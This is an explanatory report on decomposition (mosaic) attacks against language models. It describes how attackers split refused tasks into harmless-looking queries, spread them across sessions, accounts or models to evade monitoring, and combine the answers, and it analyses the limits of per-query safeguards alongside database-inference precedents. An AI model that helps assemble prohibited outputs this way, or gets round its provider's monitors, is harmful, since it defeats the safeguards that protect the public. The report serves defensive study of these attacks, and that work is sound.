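# Decomposition attacks: assembling prohibited AI outputs from permitted pieces

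## What a decomposition attack is

A decomposition attack is a way to get a prohibited result from an artificial intelligence model without asking for it. The attacker splits a task that the model would refuse into smaller requests that each look harmless, then combines the answers outside the model. The targets are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which produce text and computer code on request. The companies that run them forbid some uses, such as help with weapons or with breaking into computers, and enforce the rules with safeguards built into the product.

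Many of those safeguards check one request at a time. Since 2023, researchers have argued that this cannot be enough, because harmless parts can combine into a harmful whole. How far they are right depends on the logic of the argument, what attackers know, and what the companies can see.

### How a deployed model refuses

The innermost safeguard is trained refusal. During training, the developer rewards the model for declining certain requests, so the model itself learns to refuse them. Each time the user writes, the model receives the whole current conversation and, by default, nothing from any other.

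The filters around a model are usually classifiers, which are separate models that score text for prohibited content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair built at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The input classifier scores the user's text. The output classifier scores the answer piece by piece as the model writes it and can cut it off partway, but it does not receive the question. The team tested different combinations on a sample of prompts from a programme that paid outsiders to break the safeguards. The attack success rate (the share of attempted tasks that the attacker completes) was about 14% with trained refusal alone, 2% with the input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. Even a model with no refusal training had a rate of only about 16% on the same prompts, probably because the attackers had reworded the questions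 so heavily.

An answer can look harmless to a filter that checks it without the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore tested an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the conversation that led to it. Attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries against the older pair of classifiers and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, a little under half the rate. A later version that needs less compute flagged 0.05% of real traffic. The flag rate matters to a provider as much as the number of attacks stopped, because it caps the false-positive rate, the share of legitimate requests that a safeguard wrongly blocks.

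OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, uses similar layers. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists safety training, classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity while it writes, and scanning of certain conversations to block unsafe answers in real time.

A per-query safeguard is a refusal rule or filter based only on the current request and its answer. Trained refusal and exchange classifiers do somewhat better when a conversation has several messages, but if every request arrives in a fresh conversation, they have no more information than any other per-query safeguard.

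### Split, ask, combine

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes the attack as an algorithm. A decomposer, which is the person or model that splits the task, writes a batch of subquestions. Each one goes through any filters the provider runs to the target model, which is the safeguarded model whose answers the attacker wants. The decomposer notes the part of each answer that is relevant to the real task, and can use these notes to write another batch. Finally, it uses the notes to answer the original question, which the target model never receives.

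As a harmless example, suppose that every business in a town has a policy against helping with surprise parties, and Maria wants to throw one for her colleague Tom.

- **Split.** She works out that she needs a cake for thirty, a hall on Saturday evening, a band, and a reason for Tom to be elsewhere until seven.
- **Ask.** She orders the cake from a baker, books the hall, hires the band, and buys two cinema tickets for Tom and a friend.
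- **Combine.** She sends out the invitations herself, gets everyone into the hall by half past six, and has the friend bring Tom through the door.

No supplier could infer the plan from its own order. The evening is a surprise party because Tom does not know about it, and that fact is not in any of the orders.

The example also shows that combining the pieces can take work. If Maria wants "Surprise, Tom!" on the cake, the baker will refuse, so she has to order a plain cake and do the icing at home. She must be able to do any step that would reveal the plan herself. The baker gets the same order every week from families with ordinary birthdays. A cake for thirty is a dual-use request, one that both legitimate users and attackers have reason to make, and a baker who refused all such orders would stop Maria but lose most of their business.

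*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents (models that carry out actions with software tools), offers a usable definition of a harmless piece. When a task is split, no single subtask may contain both the capability and the specific values that together make the task harmful. For example, in a request to take Tom to the cinema this Saturday until seven, the capability is taking somebody to the cinema, and the values are Tom, this Saturday and until seven. Three guard models, which label requests as safe or unsafe, checked each subtask without seeing the original task or the neighbouring subtasks. "Harmless" here therefore means harmless to a judge who sees the piece alone, which is a weaker property than being harmless.

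### Where the pieces can go

An attacker can spread the pieces across the turns of one conversation, separate sessions, several accounts, or different models. The provider sees progressively less of the attack, in roughly that order.

When an attacker makes every request in one conversation, the provider and the model both have access to the full set. A filter that scores only the latest message may still miss the pattern, but the provider can change the filter to score earlier messages too.

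When an attacker splits requests across separate sessions under one account, the model answers each session without access to the others. The provider can still link the sessions through the account if it keeps records and reviews them. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) assumes a defender in this position, one that tracks a user's queries under a stable account and blocks the user once the accumulated evidence points to misuse.

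An attack spread across several accounts is harder to detect. The same company still receives every piece, but under different names, so it needs linkage, meaning evidence that the requests come from the same person or group. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may rotate accounts to evade a defender who relies on a stable identifier.

If the attacker sends the pieces to different models, there may be no company that has the full set. Some pieces can go to a competitor's model and others to a model on the attacker's own computer, where no provider has a record of them. Brown and colleagues describe an attacker with a weak model of this kind, which will attempt any task but can't do hard ones. The attacker sends only the subquestions to the target model, and the weak model combines the answers, so the finished product exists only on the attacker's machine.

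### How it differs from a jailbreak

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses "jailbreak" to mean a prompt designed to get past a model's refusal training and obtain harmful help. Maria would be attempting one if she told the baker a story about why the rule did not apply to her, and she would succeed if the baker then agreed to help with a surprise party. When a jailbreak works, the model writes something it should have refused to write.

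Two kinds of jailbreak are easily confused with decomposition. The first is gradual escalation, in which the attacker starts with an innocent conversation and moves in small steps until the model produces an answer it would have refused at the start. Unlike the answers in a decomposition attack, that final answer is itself prohibited.

The other hides a forbidden word or request in fragments. The attacker scatters them through a long input and tells the model to join them and respond, so the model ends up with the whole forbidden request. Cunningham and colleagues call these reconstruction attacks. They found that the attacks could get past an input classifier but often became detectable once the model began to answer, because the reassembly resembled ciphers that the classifiers could already block. The disguise also worsens the model's performance. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science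 questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, and 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that fragmented the request and disguised the output. Plainly worded pieces of a split task need no disguise and should avoid this loss, but the model cannot adapt its help to a goal it has not been told about.

In 2024, Glukhov and colleagues distinguished decomposition attacks from escalation and fragment-hiding by the target model's outputs. Escalation and fragment-hiding both depend on the model producing a prohibited output, which an output filter could catch. Filters of the time could miss it, since attackers have also gotten models to answer in coded language that an output-only classifier cannot interpret, but a better filter would find the prohibited content. In a decomposition attack, no single answer need be prohibited, so even a filter that judged every answer correctly would let all of them through.

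Attackers can combine decomposition with jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues report that the people Anthropic paid to attack its classifiers tried breaking tasks into innocuous parts alongside role-play and encodings, and an attacker may need a jailbreak for one piece that the model still refuses. But a good score against jailbreaks is weak evidence about how well a model resists decomposition. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests on cyberattacks, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Those tests consist of requests for help that OpenAI disallows, so they don't include the well-made pieces of a split task, which OpenAI allows.

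### The strong claim and the weak claim

The strong claim is that no per-query safeguard can stop a decomposition attack, however good its judgement. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) came close to saying this. It introduced the term "mosaic prompt" for a set of permitted requests whose outputs combine into a prohibited one, and called defence against such prompts "in most cases futile" because the filter has no access to the other pieces or to the structure that joins them. A safeguard that refuses everything would work, so the strong claim can only apply to safeguards that leave the model useful.

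The weak form says that per-query safeguards leave a gap, and that somebody has to measure how large it is for a given model, task and attacker. The quantity to measure is uplift, which is how much better an attacker does with the target model than without it. For a set of tasks $T$, Brown and colleagues define it as

$$\Delta(T) = r_{\text{attack}}(T) - r_{\text{weak}}(T),$$

where $r_{\text{attack}}$ is the share of tasks that the attacker completes with the target model's help and $r_{\text{weak}}$ is the share that the attacker's own weak model completes alone. If the weak model manages 20 tasks in 100 and the attack manages 55, the uplift is 35 percentage points. If both manage 55, the attacker has collected a pile of harmless answers and gained nothing from them.

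Which form is nearer the truth turns on three questions.

A useful split leaves the difficult part of the work to the target model and keeps the incriminating part out of every request. Some tasks may have no such split, because the difficult part is also the incriminating part. Any text can be split into letters, which any useful model must be able to output, but an attacker who requests a text letter by letter must already know it, as Glukhov and colleagues conceded in 2023. Tests by Brown and colleagues suggest that splitting helps a great deal but often fails. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 3% of their harmful questions when asked directly and 42.0% of the supposedly innocent subquestions. For GPT-5, the figures were about 1% and 48.3%.

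**Can the attacker find it?** Maria knows the parts of a party. Somebody who wants a model's help because they do not understand a task may not know its parts, or which permitted requests would supply them. Glukhov and colleagues listed this knowledge as a condition of the attack, though they also thought the model might sometimes supply the structure itself. This condition also makes the figures above harder to interpret, because the attacker in those tests was a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. The unanswered subquestions may be partly due to its limited ability rather than the target models' caution.

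**Can the provider see the pieces together?** The 2023 argument assumes that each piece arrives in a separate context and that the filter checks only that context. This assumption doesn't hold for a stateful monitor, a safeguard that also uses earlier requests, and providers have begun to deploy such monitors. The July 2026 card for GPT-5.6 mentions automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations. For Astra, OpenAI says that it applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts it has assessed as higher risk and monitors high-risk users over a wider context. So a proof of the strong claim would show that one component is inadequate, but not how the whole product performs. There is little published evidence on that so far. The Astra card reports gains on conversations in which no single message reveals the user's intent, and OpenAI also ran those tests with a safeguard that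 combines signals from several conversations. However, the tests covered self-harm and violence, where the warning signs are quite different from those of a technical task split into pieces.

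## Precedents in state secrecy and statistical databases

"Mosaic" was a legal term before Glukhov and colleagues applied it to prompts in 2023. In American secrecy law, the mosaic theory is the argument that the government may withhold a harmless fact if an adversary could combine it with others to learn something damaging. Computer scientists in the 1970s studied the same problem in databases, where they could determine exactly when harmless answers together reveal a secret.

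### The mosaic theory in court

Robb (1978), a federal appeals judge, gave a much-cited statement of the theory in *Halkin v. Helms*. Twenty-seven people and organisations that had opposed the Vietnam War alleged that the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications, had intercepted their international messages without warrants. The agency had searched the messages it collected for names on watchlists, which at one time or another included about 1,200 Americans. The plaintiffs wanted the NSA to say whether it had their messages, and argued that answering would not expose its methods.

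Robb called this naive. A foreign organisation that had written to several of the plaintiffs could compare the messages the NSA had intercepted with those it had missed, and infer which circuits the agency monitored. He wrote that intelligence gathering was "more akin to the construction of a mosaic" than to a cloak-and-dagger affair. The court refused to order an answer, and the plaintiffs could not pursue their claims without one.

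A year later the government tried to stop a private magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing Howard Morland's article on how hydrogen bombs work. The magazine maintained that everything in the article was already public. The government claimed that it could censor even public information if the facts became dangerous once "drawn together, synthesized and collated," in the words of the trial judge, Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*

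Warren blocked publication partly on that claim and partly because the article contained concepts he could not find in public sources. He gave weight to the skill Morland needed to pick out the relevant facts from public material and ask the right questions, which not every reader of the same sources could have done. The government's Nth Country Experiment had explored a similar question in the 1960s. Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb also requires a large industry and a team of scientists. He thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid some failed approaches and build a bomb sooner, which is the kind of effect called uplift in discussions of AI models.

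The ban lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. The magazine asked the court to lift it because other publications had by then made the article's key concepts public, according to a later ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). The government itself eventually moved to dismiss the injunction. No appeals court ruled on whether the government may censor a combination of public facts.

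In 1985 the U.S. Supreme Court adopted the mosaic reasoning in *CIA v. Sims*. The case concerned MKULTRA, a Cold War programme in which the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) paid for research on brainwashing and interrogation. The Court let the agency withhold the researchers' names. It also let the agency withhold their institutions' names, because someone who knew the project could often deduce the researcher from the institution. It held that the agency's director may withhold "superficially innocuous information" that could lead an observer to an intelligence source. The Court also said that a foreign government could learn something from knowing that the CIA subscribed to an obscure technical journal, even though anyone could buy the journal.

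The inference from institution to researcher is plausible, but a court can do little to check such claims, because the other pieces of the mosaic may be classified, or an adversary may have them without the government's knowledge. The justices also thought that merely explaining why a fact must stay secret could inform a foreign agency, and that judges should defer to a director who knows "the whole picture". An official can therefore claim that a fact belongs to some dangerous combination without identifying the combination. Nobody outside the agency can show that it doesn't exist, so an official who withholds too much is unlikely to be proved wrong.

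David Pozen, then a law student, criticised the mosaic theory in the *Yale Law Journal* in 2005. WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts* reported his view that it is by its nature "especially prone to abuse". Just Security notes that since the September 2001 attacks the government has used the theory more often to resist requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to government records. Jaffer (2010) argues in *The Mosaic Theory* that the theory is uncontroversial as a description, since small facts do become significant in combination. But people usually use it to argue for doing something, and the description alone doesn't establish that any particular piece is dangerous.

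### Databases that answer only in totals

In April 1982 a district court applied mosaic reasoning to totals. It ruled that the Navy did not have to release the quantities of prescription drugs it had supplied to the office of Congress's physician, even without patients' names, because someone who knew what each drug treats might learn intimate things about the patients. An appeal was pending when the Department of Justice reported the ruling.

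Outsiders can often calculate the risk from totals, unlike the risk in *Sims*. A statistical database holds confidential records about individuals but answers only questions about groups, such as how many people have a certain job or what they earn altogether. Suppose ten salaries total 600,000 and nine of them total 545,000. Neither total reveals anyone's pay on its own, but the difference between them is the tenth person's salary, 55,000.

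In *Secure Databases* (1979), Dobkin, Jones and Lipton pointed out that the access controls of the time had "no notion of a history of information already given out", and concluded that they were the wrong tool for the problem. Nobody made the same objection to per-query safeguards for language models until 44 years later.

An obvious defense is to refuse questions about small groups. The rule must also cover very large groups, because subtracting the total for everyone except one person from the total for everyone gives that person's value. So a database with $n$ records and a minimum group size of $k$ answers only questions about groups of $k$ to $n-k$ people.

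Denning, Denning and Schwartz showed in *The Tracker* (1979) that this does not help much. They used an invented college with 12 employees and set $k$ at 2, so the database would answer only questions about groups of 2 to 10 people. Dodd is the only woman who is a computer science professor, so the database would refuse a question about her alone. It would answer that the five women earn $90,000 in total and that the four women who are not computer science professors earn $75,000. The difference, $15,000, is Dodd's salary.

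That method needs a new pair of groups for every target. Denning and colleagues also found a general tracker, which is a single group that an attacker can use to answer any forbidden question about the database. In the college, the seven men will do:

| Group | People | Total salary |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 7 | $104,000 |
| Women | 5 | $90,000 |
| Men, plus Dodd | 8 | $119,000 |
| Women, plus Dodd (already one of them) | 5 | $90,000 |

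The last two totals cover everybody once and Dodd twice. They sum to $209,000, the whole college earns $194,000, and the extra $15,000 is Dodd's salary. If $C$ is the forbidden small group, $T$ the tracker, $\bar{T}$ everybody outside it, and $q$ the total for a group, the rule is

$$q(C) = q(C \cup T) + q(C \cup \bar{T}) - q(T) - q(\bar{T}).$$

The attack works whenever the tracker has between $2k$ and $n-2k$ members, because adding fewer than $k$ people to the tracker group, or to everyone outside it, cannot take either group past the size limits.

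Raising the minimum group size $k$ is a poor remedy because attacks can still work when the limits rule out many of the questions the database is meant to answer. General trackers can exist until $k$ exceeds a quarter of the number of records, and a related method that uses two groups, one inside the other, can work until $k$ exceeds a third. With $k$ at 4, the college database would answer only questions about groups of 4 to 8 people, and the attacker could still recover Dodd's $50 political contribution.

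Trackers also seem easy to find. Denning and colleagues cited work by Jan Schlörer in which, under simplified assumptions, more than 99% of the possible groups would often work as trackers, so an attacker could find one by guessing. They acknowledged that nobody had made a definitive study of real databases.

A request for the men's total earnings is dual-use, since any personnel office might make it. But the attacker needs some knowledge of the target. An attacker who knows only that Dodd is a woman in the computer science department will find two people who fit, and can learn that one of them earns $15,000 but not which one.

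### Checking the history

A database can also use a query auditor, an early form of stateful monitor, which compares each new question with all the earlier questions and answers. The auditor refuses a question if the answer, combined with earlier ones, would reveal someone's confidential data. After disclosing the total for ten salaries, it would refuse to give the total for nine of them, because the difference between the totals is the tenth salary.

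How much computation this takes depends on the data. When the answers are sums of salaries, each one is a linear equation, and the auditor can check fairly quickly whether the equations together determine any one person's salary. The check is much harder when the secret is a yes or no, such as whether a person has a disease. The auditor must then check whether any person has the same value in every pattern of yeses and noes that fits the past answers. For 100 people there are $2^{100}$ possible patterns before the answers rule any out, and no known method is fast in every case.

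Refusals can also leak information, as lecture slides from UT Austin explain. Suppose a user asks for the highest salary among Anna, Ben and Carla, and the answer is 90,000. The user then asks for the highest salary among Anna and Ben. If one of them earns 90,000, the auditor can answer, since the user won't know which one does. If neither does, a truthful answer would reveal that Carla earns 90,000, so the auditor refuses. But a user who understands this rule can deduce Carla's salary from the refusal.

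The remedy is for the auditor to decide using only the past questions, the past answers and the wording of the new question. The user already has all of these, so a refusal adds no information. But because the auditor doesn't look at the true answer to the new question, it must refuse whenever any possible answer would be revealing. It would never answer the question about Anna and Ben, even when the true answer was safe.

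An auditor also has to decide whose history to check. If Ravi asks for the ten-person total and Sofia asks for the nine-person total, neither history looks suspicious, but together they can subtract one total from the other and learn the tenth person's value. The auditor can prevent this by treating all users as one person, but then Sofia may be refused because of what Ravi asked, and a popular database soon has to refuse many ordinary requests.

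### Noise and a leakage budget

Some designers preferred to add a random error to every answer, so that subtracting one total from another no longer gave an exact salary. Dinur and Nissim showed in 2003 that this protection can be limited. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* explains that an attacker can recover a secret about nearly everyone in a database from noisy answers to a modestly large number of simple questions.

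Each of $n$ people has a secret yes or no, and the database returns the number of yeses in any group, with an error of at most $E$. The attacker asks about every possible group, then looks for a list of yeses and noes whose count for each group is within $E$ of the database's answer. The people whom the list wrongly marks as no form one of these groups. Its true count is its full size, the list's count is zero, and the database's answer is within $E$ of both, so the group has at most $2E$ members. The same reasoning applies to the people whom the list wrongly marks as yes, so the list is wrong about at most $4E$ people. With 10,000 people and errors of up to 100, it is right about at least 96% of them.

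If the errors in a database's answers are well below $\sqrt{n}$, or 100 for a database of 10,000 people, an attacker can uncover the secret data without asking about every possible group, which would be infeasible. Randomly chosen groups are enough, and the attacker needs not many more groups than there are people. A database that answers that many questions must add much more noise to keep the data secret.

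This discovery led to differential privacy, which limits how much the answers can reveal about any one person. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, describe it as ensuring that no person's data significantly affects the probability of any outcome. Formally, a randomised procedure $M$ satisfies it at level $\varepsilon$ if, for any two databases $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's record and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

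$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S].$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, changing one person's record can make any answer at most about 1.11 times as likely. If the database gives ten such answers, each with fresh noise, the factors multiply to $e^{1}$, or about 2.72, which is the limit for a single answer with $\varepsilon = 1$. Under this composition rule, the values of $\varepsilon$ add up, so the operator can set a total leakage budget and subtract each answer's $\varepsilon$ from it. Answering more questions within the same budget requires more noise in each answer. A standard method for counts adds an average error of $1/\varepsilon$, or ten people when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1.

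All users of the data share one budget, so Ravi and Sofia cannot exceed it by pooling their answers. When it runs out, the operator has to stop answering queries from anyone. Glukhov and colleagues later adapted this kind of accounting to language models.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A database operator knows exactly what to protect and what people can ask. The secret is a value in a known record, the questions are sums and counts over known groups, and arithmetic determines how much each answer narrows the secret down. "Dangerous knowledge" has no such definition, because a language model's users can ask anything they can put into words, and how far an answer helps them depends on what they already have.

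Adding noise to answers does not work well for AI models either. It suits statistics because an analyst who wants average pay doesn't need Dodd's salary, so the database can obscure his salary and still give a useful average. An attacker and a chemistry student who ask a model the same question want the same content, and an answer wrong enough to stop the attacker is useless to the student.

Combining the pieces is also easier in a database attack. Anyone can subtract 545,000 from 600,000, and the tracker formula works for every database that has a tracker. There is no general formula for combining the pieces of a technical task, and Warren thought that even Morland's public facts had taken expertise to assemble. The database results therefore prove that a secret can leak even when a safeguard's rule is applied correctly to every answer, but they don't show how often that would happen with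 a language model.

A company that has no defined secret to protect, but refuses requests because they might be part of something larger, is in much the same position as the CIA in *Sims*. It can nearly always imagine a dangerous combination, and a legitimate user can do little to show that there isn't one.

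## The formal argument against judging queries one at a time

Language models have no counterpart to the tracker formula, so an argument that permitted answers can add up to a prohibited one needs a more general premise. In 2023, Glukhov and colleagues used the fact that long texts consist of shorter ones.

### A prohibited whole with permitted parts

They treat a filter as a rule for sorting texts. The provider chooses a set $P$ of permitted texts. The filter passes on any text $x$ that belongs to $P$ and replaces any other with a permitted text $x'$, such as "I am unable to answer":

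$$f(x) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } x \in P \\ x' & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The other ingredient comes from the philosophy of language. By the principle of compositionality, the meaning of a complex expression depends on the meanings of its parts and on how they fit together. If $w$ is a prohibited text, $e_1$ to $e_n$ are its parts and $S$ is the structure that joins them, then

$$w = S(\{e_1, e_2, \ldots, e_n\}).$$

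In Maria's case, $w$ is a complete plan for Tom's surprise party, which every business in town would refuse to write. The parts are the cake, the hall, the band and the cinema tickets. $S$ is the knowledge that joins them: who has to be where by half past six, and that Tom must not find out.

Suppose every part belongs to $P$ and Maria requests each one in a fresh conversation. The filter correctly classifies the cake as permitted, lets it through, and does the same with the other parts. Maria then applies $S$ to the parts at home and obtains $w$, even though the filter made no mistakes. The filter never had access to $S$ or to more than one part at a time.

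This follows from the definition of $f$, which depends only on $x$. The filter must treat identical orders identically, whoever places them and whatever else they have bought. If it approves a family's order for a cake for thirty, it must also approve the same order from Maria. Better judgement would not help, because the two cases differ only in facts that the filter does not receive.

Glukhov and colleagues note that Isaac Asimov had already used the idea in fiction. His robots are forbidden to harm people, but several of them together poison someone, each taking a step that seems harmless to it.

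The argument is less straightforward for filters that check requests. Glukhov and colleagues assume that a permitted answer usually comes from a permitted request, but they allow for exceptions. A request can reveal a purpose that the answer does not, as it would if Maria told the baker what the cake was for.

In *Position*, a revised version of the argument, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) add that an attacker can spread the parts over several accounts or publicly available models, which they claim makes the whole impossible to track. They acknowledge that they did not consider "global" filters, which use several sources of information at once. They expect mosaic prompts to work against those too, but the formula does not establish this. A monitor that had all of Maria's orders would lack only $S$, and it might guess $S$ from the orders.

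### Two results about reading a single text

The 2023 paper also contains two impossibility results about a filter's ability to determine the meaning of a single text. These are separate from the mosaic argument, though easy to confuse with it.

One result rests on Rice's theorem, from 1953, which shows that no algorithm can determine for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A filter meant to recognise harmful programs by their behaviour therefore cannot be right about every program. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem, which applies to idealised machines with unlimited memory, does not strictly cover real computers. In the revised version, they add that attackers may not be able to find or use the programs that a filter cannot classify.

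The other result concerns encryption. A model that follows instructions well enough can encrypt its answer with a cipher the user can undo. A filter ought to forbid the encrypted version of a forbidden text, since the user can recover the original. But for any permitted text, some cipher turns a forbidden text into it. If the filter has no information about which ciphers the user knows, it must forbid everything or nothing.

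Glukhov and colleagues argue that, in the worst case, an output filter that allows as few as two different answers can let out any forbidden text, because the model can encode the text in binary and use one answer for 0 and the other for 1. This attack requires the model to follow an instruction about the forbidden text itself, so a good filter on requests could stop it. It is not a decomposition attack as this report uses the term, because the target model receives the whole task.

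The mosaic argument does not depend on either result, because even a filter that could analyse every program and break every cipher would not stop Maria from getting the cake.

### How small the pieces can get

So far the argument has assumed only that the parts are permitted. Any text can be split into permitted letters, but an attacker who requests them one by one must already know the text. A single request for the whole text would teach the attacker everything, but the model would refuse it. In a useful split, the pieces are small enough to pass the filter and large enough to contain something the attacker does not know. Being able to split any text into letters does not guarantee that a useful split exists. That depends on the task and the attacker, and Glukhov and colleagues themselves say that researchers would have to assess the practical risk case by case.

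A provider could also make per-query checks safe, without solving any of these problems, by limiting users to a fixed list of requests and answers and checking in advance every combination a user could assemble. Glukhov and colleagues describe such a restriction, which they call prompt templates. The model would be little more than a large lookup table, and they warn that the checking could be unreasonably expensive. A list of only 1,000 answers contains more than eight trillion different sets of five.

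### When refusing one piece is enough

The formula $w = S(\{e_1, \ldots, e_n\})$ also allows an exception. The attacker cannot complete $w$ without every necessary part, so a safeguard that can withhold one of them does not need to recognise the plan.

Suppose the party has to be in Tom's own flat and Maria has no key. She needs a locksmith to let her in while Tom is at the cinema. Hardly any honest customer asks a locksmith to open somebody else's home without permission, so the locksmith can refuse all such requests and lose almost no business. His refusal stops the party, even though he judged the request on its own and did not need to know about the cake or the band.

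The mosaic argument fails for a task if every workable way of doing it includes a piece that legitimate users have no use for and that the attacker cannot produce or get elsewhere. This condition is hard to meet. If Maria can hire a hall, the locksmith's refusal only makes her change the venue. If a neighbour has a spare key, she does not need the locksmith. The baker's refusal to write "Surprise, Tom!" achieved nothing because Maria could do the icing herself. She might also split the locksmith's job into several innocent errands, so the piece must remain objectionable, or become useless to her, however she divides it.

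A single fact can meet the condition. Glukhov and colleagues looked at questions on which their own attack had failed, and suggested that a purely factual question may have no good decomposition because the answer can't be worked out by reasoning. For example, nothing about halls or bands implies Tom's date of birth. Sofia could narrow it down by asking whether it is before July, but that is still recognisably a question about his date of birth, so a filter could refuse it too.

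Many necessary facts and tools do have legitimate uses, though, so refusing to supply them involves a trade-off. A provider may well withhold a piece that one honest customer in 10,000 needs, but probably not one that a tenth of its customers need. The strong claim therefore holds for tasks in which each piece that a refusal could usefully withhold is needed by many legitimate users. Finding out how many dangerous tasks are like this would require studying the tasks themselves.

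### Measuring what the attacker learns

In 2024, Glukhov and colleagues asked how much an attacker learns from all the outputs together, rather than which outputs to forbid. They distinguished two types of attacker by what counts as success for each.

A security adversary wants the model to produce an output from a prohibited set. A request scores 1 if the model does so and 0 if it doesn't, and the model is secure if no request scores 1. Most jailbreak tests work this way. An inferential adversary wants the answer to a forbidden question, and succeeds to the extent that the model's outputs make the adversary more confident in that answer.

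Suppose Tom suspects there will be a party and wants to know which of the town's four halls it will be in. The clerk at the town's information desk isn't allowed to tell him, but she does answer ordinary questions about the halls. Tom initially thinks each hall is equally likely, so his belief in the right one is 0.25. He asks which halls are still free on Saturday evening and which have a stage big enough for a band. Her answers raise his belief in the right hall to 0.9, though she never mentioned a party.

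If $p$ is the attacker's belief in the correct answer beforehand and $p'$ is the belief afterwards, the impermissible information leakage is

$$\text{leakage} = p' \ln \frac{p'}{p}.$$

Leakage is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. For Tom, the leakage is $0.9 \times \ln(0.9/0.25)$. Since $\ln(3.6)$ is about 1.28, he has gained about 1.15 nats.

The logarithm alone is a standard measure of information, and Glukhov and colleagues explain why they multiplied it by $p'$. Compare an attacker whose belief rises from 0.1 to 0.9 with one whose belief rises from 0.001 to 0.009. Both have become nine times as confident, so the logarithm is about 2.20 in each case. But the first attacker is now nearly sure of the answer, while the second still thinks it is almost certainly wrong. Multiplying by the final belief separates them:

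| Belief before | Belief after | Logarithm of the ratio | Leakage in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.98 |
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 2.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 1.28 | 1.15 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

In the last row, the attacker already knows most of the answer. If Tom had been 80% sure of the hall before he went to the desk, the clerk's answers would have leaked only 0.11 nats. Like uplift, the measure counts only what the model adds. But it measures confidence in an answer rather than completed tasks, and an attacker may know exactly what to do and still be unable to do it.

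### A leakage budget over several queries

A provider that wants a guarantee has to control the leakage before it happens. It does not know in advance exactly what the model will write, and a forbidden question may have several forbidden answers. Glukhov and colleagues therefore take an average over the possible records $h$ of the attacker's questions and the model's answers, and add up the leakage for each answer $a$ in the forbidden set $A$:

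$$L = \sum_{h} \Pr(h) \sum_{a \in A} p(a \mid h) \ln \frac{p(a \mid h)}{p(a)}.$$

Only forbidden answers count, so the provider would not mind if Tom became convinced, rightly or wrongly, that there was no party.

A safeguard meets the single-query standard at level $\varepsilon$ if $L$ is at most $\varepsilon$ for every question that an attacker could ask and every attacker that the provider has considered. The provider would like a similar guarantee for $k$ queries together. It could look for the worst possible set of $k$ questions, but the number of combinations is far too large. The attacker may also ask every question in a separate conversation, so Glukhov and colleagues require a safeguard that works without any record of earlier questions. They then derive a limit for $k$ queries from the limit for one:

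$$L_k \le k\varepsilon + \sum_{j=2}^{k} D_j.$$

The first term is a simple sum, as in differential privacy budgets. The second term, which has no counterpart in differential privacy, contains $D_j$, a measure of how strongly answer $j$ depends on the earlier answers once the forbidden answer is fixed.

A true mosaic appears in this second term. Suppose Tom has narrowed the party down to the north hall and the south hall, and thinks them equally likely. A friend mentions that it will be in the hall with the red door. Tom doesn't know the colour of either door, so he learns nothing about the location. The clerk then tells him that the north hall has the red door. He would have learned nothing about the location from that alone either, but with both facts he is certain the party is in the north hall. Each answer alone leaks 0 nats, while the pair leaks $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats, all of it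 in the dependence term.

The term disappears if the answers are independent once the forbidden answer is fixed. Glukhov and colleagues suggest that this could hold if there is a single true value and every output follows from it by a fixed rule. For example, a hotel room's floor and number both follow from which room it is, whereas the friend's remark about the red door also depends on the paintwork. Many technical tasks probably resemble the red door example, because they involve facts that are useless until the attacker has the others. A provider that assumes this independence leaves the strongest version of the attack out of its analysis.

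### What a guarantee costs

To show that a safeguard can meet the standard, Glukhov and colleagues adapted randomised response, a technique for protecting people who answer sensitive survey questions. The safeguard returns the model's answer with probability $t$. Otherwise it returns something that reveals nothing, such as an empty reply. If the largest expected leakage from any single answer is $L_{\max}$, the provider sets

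$$t = \min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{L_{\max}},\; 1\right).$$

The average leakage per query is then at most $t \times L_{\max}$, which is no more than $\varepsilon$. Because the empty replies are sent at random, they give no hint of what the answer would have been, unlike the refusals of a database auditor that decides after looking at the true answer.

Suppose the provider is prepared to leak 0.5 nats over ten queries and assumes that there is no dependence between them. Each query can leak 0.05 nats. If the worst answer leaks 1.15 nats, as in Tom's case, then

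$$t = \frac{0.05}{1.15} \approx 0.043.$$

The model may answer about 4% of the time. Someone who asked ten questions would have roughly a 64% chance of getting ten empty replies.

Honest users get the same treatment. Glukhov and colleagues prove that if empty replies are worth nothing to a user, the expected value of the service falls to exactly $t$ times its former value. In this example, users would lose about 96% of that value.

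A cleverer safeguard might do better, so they also prove a limit for every safeguard that meets the single-query standard. It concerns users who, like the attacker, want to learn the answer to some question. If $U$ is the amount that such a user can expect to learn from one answer, then

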